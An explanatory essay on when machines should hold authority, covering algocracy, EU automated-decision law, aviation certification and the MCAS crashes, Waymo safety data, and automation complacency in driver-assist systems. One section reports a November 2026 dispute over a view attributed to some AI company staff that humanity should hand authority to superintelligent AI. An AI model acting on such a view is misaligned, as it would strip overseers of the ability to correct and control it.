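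Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* considers public decisions. He defines "algocracy" as a system of governance in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part. A tax office that uses software to choose whom to audit would qualify, even if an official approves each audit.

Danaher builds on an argument by the philosopher David Estlund. Suppose that some outcomes of public decisions are better than others, regardless of how the decisions were made, and that some people are better at identifying the better outcomes. If good outcomes make a procedure legitimate, it seems that those people should have most of the power. Estlund presented this as a problem for anyone who judges government only by results. Danaher replaces the knowledgeable elite with algorithms, and the argument works just as well. His version closely resembles the case for the dosing software, applied to a whole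 society.

Citizens may need to vote on taxes because they disagree about goals, whereas airline passengers, who have all chosen the same destination, don't need to vote on how to land the plane. Danaher argues that legitimacy depends on procedures as well as outcomes. Cruel treatment of witnesses, for example, would not become acceptable even if it produced more accurate verdicts. He worries most about opacity. If an algorithm's reasons for recommending a tax audit are too complex for humans to understand, the official who approves the audit is poorly placed to second-guess them, and the taxpayer can't challenge them. Danaher doubts that society can resist such systems or adapt to them without giving up other things it values.

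A machine may also lack the right to be obeyed even if it decides better. Stephen Darwall objected to Raz that a client might do better by following a financial adviser's instructions but wouldn't be answerable to the adviser for ignoring them. Nathan Adams would add that an authority must be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with its power. It is hard to see how current software could meet the second requirement.

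Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the state in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*. They argue that a human must remain answerable for a "non-delegable core" of public decisions, however capable algorithms become. Because their claim is about accountability, it would hold even if a machine were proven to govern better. They also accept that a government fails the public if it refuses to use a system that would clearly help.

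The stakes are higher still when a decision can take away someone's liberty or life. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and BJ Strawser argue that robots can't make moral judgements for the right reasons. People might reasonably want a judge who can recognise a defendant as someone with rights and who is troubled by the possibility of a wrongful sentence. Few people would appoint a psychopath as a judge, even one with an excellent record. Tasks such as sorting recycling don't require this kind of moral understanding.

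But if an automated system killed fewer innocent people than human decision-makers would, insisting on humans would mean accepting more deaths so that someone could understand or answer for them. Accountability matters because of the victims' rights, so it would be strange to protect it by allowing more victims. This seems to count strongly in favour of machines that prevent accidents, but less so in sentencing, where people disagree about what a better decision would be.

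### The dispute of November 2026

AI executives argued publicly about these questions in late 2026. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions who said that some employees of the AI company Anthropic share the view that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, if AI proves better than every human at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control.

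Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), though neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

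Amodei responded the day the report appeared, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He thought the report had confused AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, but Axios stood by its report. His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He thought more AI agency was clearly desirable in many such cases, but said it might make sense to slow or stop some deployments, for example to limit job disruption. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

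The view attributed to Anthropic's employees resembles Raz's normal justification thesis, with little weight on his independence condition. Wang and Altman sound closer to Engin and colleagues, since they want people to keep authority over society however capable AI becomes. But they spoke briefly and didn't say what they would think if human control caused many deaths. Amodei's reply combines the two positions, judging tasks largely by results and government by both results and legitimacy. He had said earlier that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, which is close to the independence condition. Castro suggests that the executives disagree less in practice than their rhetoric implies.

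### Where a task becomes government

Amodei's distinction is clear at the extremes. Software can design a cancer drug without governing anyone, but it exercises power over patients if it decides who receives the drug first. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an earlier essay by Amodei, includes an example of governing. Mills notes that it suggested, as one possible future, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans.

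Driving is a less clear case. Taking one passenger home is a task, but a driving system also needs some policy on how to divide risk between its passengers and pedestrians. When a manufacturer installs the same policy in a million cars, it in effect makes a rule for everyone who uses the road. Manufacturers, regulators and car owners could all claim the right to set that rule.

Feeds raise the same difficulty, even though choosing one viewer's next video looks like a small personal service. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that the few employees who design such algorithms at private companies lack the proper authority to shape shared social life so extensively. Power has to be held by the right people as well as serve good purposes. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) goes further and treats social media and search as everyday cases of AI that governs. It argues that calling a system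 legitimate because it is well aligned confuses performing well with being authorised.

Open-ended instructions can also leave a machine making political decisions. The psychologist Joshua Greene, interviewed in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), asked how anyone can delegate something to a flexible machine "without delegating everything". If a mayor tells an agent to reduce congestion, the agent may have to choose between charging drivers and closing streets. Either choice would help some people and hurt others, though they never delegated anything to the agent.

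### What European law reserves for people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing an online credit application is a standard example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

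The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a company could have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a solely automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, rather than reserving decisions for people. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-trust it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

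These oversight duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into certain regulated products.

Engin and colleagues doubt that having a human formally present is enough to secure accountability. An official who can't understand an algorithm's reasons is an example of why it may not be. Neither article makes an exception for systems that decide better than people. The AI Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws, which must set how much evidence is needed to trust an automated driver or pilot.

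## How is it justified to trust an autopilot or a driverless car?

Neither airline passengers nor their pilots can check the autopilot's code, so both rely on evidence from other people. For safety-critical automation, that evidence starts with a goal that engineers can write down and a limit on where the system may operate. Regulators set a target failure rate, someone other than the maker checks the design, and operators report what goes wrong in service. Someone must also be able to switch the system off.

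### What an autopilot leaves to the crew

An airliner's autopilot can hold a heading and an altitude, or follow a route the pilots entered before departure. At suitably equipped airports it can also land the aircraft in fog. The crew still taxi, normally take off by hand, talk to air traffic control, lower the flaps and landing gear, steer around storms and decide whether to divert. They also monitor the autopilot and take over if it disconnects, which it may do when its sensors give conflicting readings.

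Engineers can state the autopilot's goal as a number, such as an altitude of 35,000 feet, and everyone on board wants the aircraft to reach it.

A driverless car has a messier goal, because it has to be safe, lawful and reasonably quick, but its passenger still chooses the destination. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, use the traffic psychologist John Michon's division of driving into three levels: planning the trip, choosing manoeuvres such as overtaking, and working the pedals and wheel. A robotaxi takes over the last two. Santoni de Sio and Fossa argue that conditional automation better serves people who want a say in manoeuvres, while some of the largest gains in freedom require full automation. A blind person, for example, gains little from a car that may ask them to take the wheel.

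A system is easier to trust when there are limits on where it operates. Fisher and colleagues point out that a system with a narrower range of functions can often run with less supervision. A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is permitted to drive, such as certain streets in certain weather. A good record inside that domain is weak evidence that the car will drive well outside it.

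US rules require airliners to have a control within each pilot's reach that quickly disconnects the autopilot. A robotaxi passenger can ask the car to pull over but can't take over driving, so trust in a robotaxi depends more on evidence gathered beforehand.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators sort failures by how much harm they would do. The worst are catastrophic failures, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people on board. The maker of a new airliner must show that each of these has an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The design must also prevent any single failure, however unlikely, from causing a catastrophe.

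The FAA's guidance on system safety derives the figure from a rough argument. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together get a budget of one accident in ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the budget equally among them:

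10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The 100 was an arbitrary round number, and nothing in the argument shows that the historical accident rate was acceptable. Still, the target is so strict that no manufacturer can prove compliance by test flights, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

Engineers calculate the probability of failure. Suppose an aircraft has two control channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target of 10⁻⁹. But this calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. If one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both, such as ice or a shared software bug, the chance rises to about 10⁻⁸, ten times the target.

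Software doesn't wear out, so engineers can't assign it a failure rate the way they can for a pump. Regulators instead require more rigorous development and testing where a fault could do more harm. Meeting those requirements is evidence of how carefully people wrote the software, but only indirect evidence of how often it will fail.

Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations. They call it a legal rather than a scientific assessment, and note that most existing standards barely cover autonomy. Certification is less independent than the definition suggests, because the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf.

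Evidence keeps accumulating after approval. Airlines must report serious incidents, and US pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. Accident investigators are independent of the regulator, so they can criticise its decisions.

### How MCAS got through

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor.

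MCAS was separate from the autopilot and worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up even more when it was already high. Boeing added MCAS to counter this by moving the horizontal tail.

The software, MCAS, used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On the first flight, operated by Lion Air, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the crew fought to raise it.

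Boeing could use a single sensor because it had classified an MCAS malfunction in normal flight as "major", well below catastrophic. The classification assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. But a US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic.

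Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, raising the limit on how far it could move the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. MCAS could also act again after the pilots had corrected it. The US transport department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the higher limit but key certification engineers did not.

Boeing also did not explain MCAS in the pilots' manual, and it had a commercial reason to keep the differences from older 737s small. It had agreed in its contract with Southwest Airlines to discount each aircraft by $1 million if the MAX required simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements.

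MCAS failed to meet most of the eight conditions. Pilots could not authorise or oversee software they didn't know about, its scope had grown beyond what key certification engineers had assessed, and the case for its competence relied on a doubtful assumption about the pilots.

The attempt to take control back from MCAS also failed. By the second crash, Boeing had told airlines how to cut off the electric motor that moved the tail. The Ethiopian Airlines crew did this, but they couldn't turn the manual wheel against the force of the air at that speed. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

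Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. Before the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once each time the nose rises too high, and never push harder than a pilot can pull. Pilots now have to train for it in a simulator.

### How often do driverless cars crash?

Driverless cars in the US have no regulatory equivalent of the one-in-a-billion target. Carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and states decide who may operate on their roads. So the public evidence comes mainly from crashes, and mostly from Waymo, because its competitors don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

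Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with police records for the same areas. Injury crashes differed most at intersections, where Waymo had 15 and human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. Waymo had 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with 93 for human drivers. The gap was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers, probably because careful driving can't prevent others from running into the car.

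An earlier peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

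The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. Driverless-car companies report scrapes that no ordinary driver would, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars over 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40), so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

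| Analysis | Who did it | Driverless miles | Result compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | The company | 271.3 million | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death; 82% fewer with any injury |
| Peer-reviewed paper, 2025 | The company's researchers | 56.7 million | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries |
| Insurance claims | Swiss Re with the company | 25.3 million | 92% fewer injury claims |
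| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | IIHS | 50 million | 68% fewer crashes a person would report to police |

The estimates for some of the smaller crash categories are much less certain. Waymo's 95% reduction in the most serious crashes is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few events, a standard calculation gives a range of about 85% to 99% for the true reduction. Teoh and colleagues found 3 cyclist crashes, which is slightly above the human rate, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69 times that rate. In Waymo's larger data set, the rate of crashes that injured cyclists was 86% lower than for human drivers.

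How safe Waymo's cars appear depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive and adds an estimate for crashes not reported to the police. The IIHS figure is based on police-reported crashes across the wider urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's benchmark may match its routes better, but its cars' rate of 0.67 is about a tenth of the human rate on that benchmark and about half on the IIHS one.

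### What the crash figures can't show

Even a crash rate 68% below the human average doesn't show that a car drives as well as a sober, attentive person, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The figure also doesn't apply to companies other than Waymo, or to driving in snow, which is rare in the cities Waymo has studied.

The IIHS data don't show whether driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the human rate on those roads, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, and Waymo had none. But a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's newer figures cover far more miles but combine deaths with serious injuries.

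About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026) estimates in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes cause injuries. But empty cars don't explain why Waymo crashes less often.

Jang also used a language model to classify crash descriptions from every company that reports to the federal regulator. Driverless cars had relatively few single-vehicle crashes and relatively few in which one car turned across another's path. In more serious rear-end crashes, they hit the car in front about once for every eight times another car hit them.

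But the companies write these descriptions themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, but the language model identified only 7 of them from the descriptions. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, who called the cars safer "on a limited scale" but thought the reporting system was too weak to monitor a large expansion.

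### Closed lanes and school buses

Waymo uses human benchmarks for surface streets, and Teoh and colleagues left freeways out of their comparison, yet several of the company's worst problems in 2026 occurred on freeways. In June, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 vehicles (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

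California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction incidents involved no collisions or injuries. It then stopped freeway rides in every market, its second such halt in California that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

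Two more recalls followed later that month, covering closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 4,488 vehicles, the whole fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871 vehicles and says Waymo was still developing a fix for the closed-lane problem.

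A software recall can repair thousands of cars without a garage visit, but only if the new software works. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses. Federal regulators are now investigating whether the recall's software fix worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

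Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions with school buses. A robotaxi that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone still adds to the count of crash-free miles, so regulators need reports of traffic violations as well as crashes. The evidence from city streets still counts, but these incidents are a good reason not to extend the same trust to freeways until Waymo has comparable evidence there.

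### Who answers when the machine drives?

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company, rather than the person in the driver's seat, must take responsibility for how a car drives before the government authorises the car as self-driving. The Act calls for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than that of the average driver.

While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors can't charge that person with offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The user must still keep the car insured and take over after a valid request from the system. Jacinta, the passenger in Porter's example, would probably have this immunity, because her car gave her too little time to respond. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for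 oversight.

The regulator can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, and withholding safety information can be a crime. Under an earlier law from 2018, the insurer pays victims first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver looks away. It originally allowed them only up to 60 km/h, on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between opposing traffic. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

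When the driver has to take over, the system must issue a clear request. If the driver doesn't respond, the system waits at least ten seconds before starting a manoeuvre to stop the car safely. The car must also record when the system was active and when it requested a takeover, so that investigators can establish who was driving. The regulation sets technical requirements and leaves each country to decide who is liable.

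### Don't manufacturers profit from overuse too?

A company that sells rides wants people to take more of them, including trips they could have walked. Teoh and colleagues note that robotaxis could lose some of their safety benefit if they add traffic. So it would be naive to trust these companies on the assumption that they have no interest in overuse.

But a robotaxi company's interest in selling more rides doesn't have to change how its cars drive. If the passenger agrees to a fare in advance, the company gains by reaching the chosen destination quickly and safely, and loses money and possibly its permit if the car crashes. Outsiders can also count crashes without asking the company about its aims.

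The profit motive is more dangerous when it affects what a company discloses or where it operates. Boeing stood to lose money if pilots needed more training. A robotaxi company has a reason to open freeway routes before it has enough evidence that its cars can handle them. Trust then depends on people outside the company who can demand evidence and stop the service, as California did.

The conflict is harder to control with partial driving automation, because the maker sells a feature that seems to drive the car while the customer remains responsible for watching the road. The British Act makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself if it is not authorised to.

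## Why do people stop supervising automation that usually works?

Partial driving automation requires drivers to watch the car, sometimes for hours, in case it makes a mistake they must correct within seconds. People are bad at this, and they tend to get worse as the automation improves.

Suppose a car fails to detect a stopped vehicle once in every 20,000 miles, and its owner commutes 30 miles a day. On average, she would drive for 667 working days, more than two and a half years, before supervising it made a difference. On all the other days she would have been just as safe looking at her phone, but she can't know in advance which days those are.

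### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about industrial plants. She wrote that designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operators' job is then mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

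Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An operator who was an expert when the plant ran automatically for only an hour a day may be close to a beginner after years of monitoring. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

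### Complacency and automation bias

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured complacency in an experiment published in 1993. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and monitored an automated system that was supposed to detect engine faults. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low. Volunteers who only monitored the system did much better than those with three tasks, so complacency seems to depend heavily on what else a person has to attend to.

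Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure it. They also discussed automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's advice too much weight. A pharmacist makes an error of omission if she overlooks a dangerous drug combination because the software raised no alert, and an error of commission if she follows the software's recommended dose even though the patient's chart contradicts it.

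Rare events are also harder to see. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites an experiment in which people briefly viewed driving scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

### Matching trust to performance

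People can trust machines too little as well as too much, so they shouldn't simply trust them less. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See distinguished calibration from resolution, which is how closely a person's trust follows differences in the system's ability. Resolution is harder for drivers. Ford designed the adaptive cruise control in its 2022 Mustang Mach-E not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake for no reason. Below 65 mph, it could respond to them. A driver whose car has often slowed down behind stopped traffic on ordinary roads therefore has good reason to expect the same on the highway, but would be wrong. The owner's manual contained general warnings but, as the NTSB noted, did not mention this limit.

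### What happens when the pilots get control back

Air France Flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic on autopilot on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable, and valid speed readings returned within about a minute. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed until its wings no longer produced enough lift and it stalled. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

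France's accident investigators reported in 2012 that the two co-pilots in the cockpit had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, or to handle unreliable speed readings there. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither identified the stall. The warning later stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected it as invalid, and it came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

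This illustrates Bainbridge's point about takeover. The autopilot disconnected at a difficult moment, leaving the aircraft to a crew with little practice at flying it in those conditions. They knew at once that the autopilot was off, so this wasn't complacency in the ordinary sense.

When pilots rely on automation, their mental skills may fade more than their hand-flying. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. The researchers suggested that pilots may keep these mental skills only if they actively follow the flight while the automation is on. The same concern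 now extends to people who work with AI assistants.

### A month with Pilot Assist or Autopilot

Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT's AgeLab lent people camera-equipped cars to see how they would adapt to partial automation over four weeks.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) followed 29 volunteers who each drove a Volvo S90 for a month with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires hands on the wheel. On highways, the drivers were more likely to eat, groom themselves or use electronics with the system on than with it off. The cars received two software updates during the research, so the drivers formed three groups. Those in the two earlier groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. Those in the last group were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn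 to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

The new software may not explain that difference. The researchers recruited drivers for the last group because they drove a lot on highways, and gave them training that emphasised the system's benefits. Drivers in every group also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, and may have done so on easy stretches where they would have been more distracted anyway.

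Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied 14 people who had never used partial automation and gave each a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot. The car inferred attention from slight turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed an icon, a flashing blue light and a written reminder. If the driver still didn't respond, it added sounds, then eventually slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

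The drivers triggered 3,858 attention warnings in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the first stage. Sixteen led to a lockout, and one driver caused 12 of those.

| Week | First-stage warnings per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

Camera footage showed the drivers becoming less attentive, although the right-hand column alone might suggest the opposite. In the seconds around first-stage warnings, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. Drivers also looked away from the road more and did more things unrelated to driving. Once a warning ended, they took their hands off again about a second sooner than they had in the first week.

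Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before its alerts became unpleasant, and that nudging the wheel would reset the timer. Some nudged it with a knee. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, attributed this to training, saying that drivers who learn that a nudge counts as paying attention will respond with a nudge. With enough repetition, this response may become a habit.

The warnings are an imperfect measure of inattention, because in about half of the first-stage cases the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Mueller and colleagues also analysed only the seconds around each warning, so they couldn't establish whether the drivers became more likely to crash.

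### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, while a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles eight days apart, killing three people. The NTSB (2026) announced in March that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes.

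One night in San Antonio, Texas, a man was driving a Ford at about 75 mph, following directions to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in his lane, possibly because its driver was very drunk. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. The Ford's emergency braking never identified the Honda as a hazard. Neither the man nor his car braked or steered to avoid the crash, which killed the Honda's driver.

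According to data recovered by the NTSB, in the five seconds before the crash the Ford's driver looked at the navigation screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Ford's software issued a warning only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the count. The software therefore classified him as attentive until the crash.

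At 3:16 one morning in Philadelphia, a 23-year-old woman drove a Ford at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The driver of a Hyundai had stopped in the Ford's lane to help the driver of a disabled Toyota. The Ford hit the Hyundai and pushed it into the Toyota, killing the drivers of both. The Ford's camera software recorded the woman's eyes as on the road for the last five seconds before the crash, but an image from the same camera showed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators asked another driver to look at a phone held there, the software consistently recorded that he was looking at the windshield.

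Alcohol makes the Philadelphia crash much harder to interpret. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis. Drunk drivers also hit stopped cars when no automation is involved. The investigators inferred overreliance partly from how she seemed to be holding her phone and from a warning 26 seconds before the crash, but they couldn't interview her or examine the phone. The San Antonio crash is better evidence, because police found no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated. But people also stare at navigation screens when they are driving without automation, which weakens the inference there too.

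The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, to require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and warns drivers promptly. It asked Ford to make the same improvements, to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and to restrict speeding. It also repeated its request for alcohol detection in all new vehicles.

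The NTSB also recommended that cars record how partial automation was operating before a crash and notify the manufacturer afterwards. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an online forum.

### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

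In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

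Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The Washington Legal Foundation, which advocates for business, points out in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury held McGee primarily responsible, and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to making carmakers liable for leaving out safety features that aren't standard. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

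### Did the name "Autopilot" encourage overreliance?

The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that choosing the word "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much. Tesla argued that jurors should not have heard the public claims its chief executive, Elon Musk, made about the system, but Bloom rejected this, according to Electrek (2026). The jury considered the car's design as well as Tesla's warnings, so the verdict doesn't show how much the name contributed.

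A survey of about 2,000 drivers by Eric Teoh of IIHS, published in 2020, better isolates the effect of the name. Teoh asked about five partial automation systems by name, without identifying the manufacturers. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. An aircraft's autopilot needs supervision too, as Tesla's defenders point out, but pilots learn this in training that most car buyers have never had.

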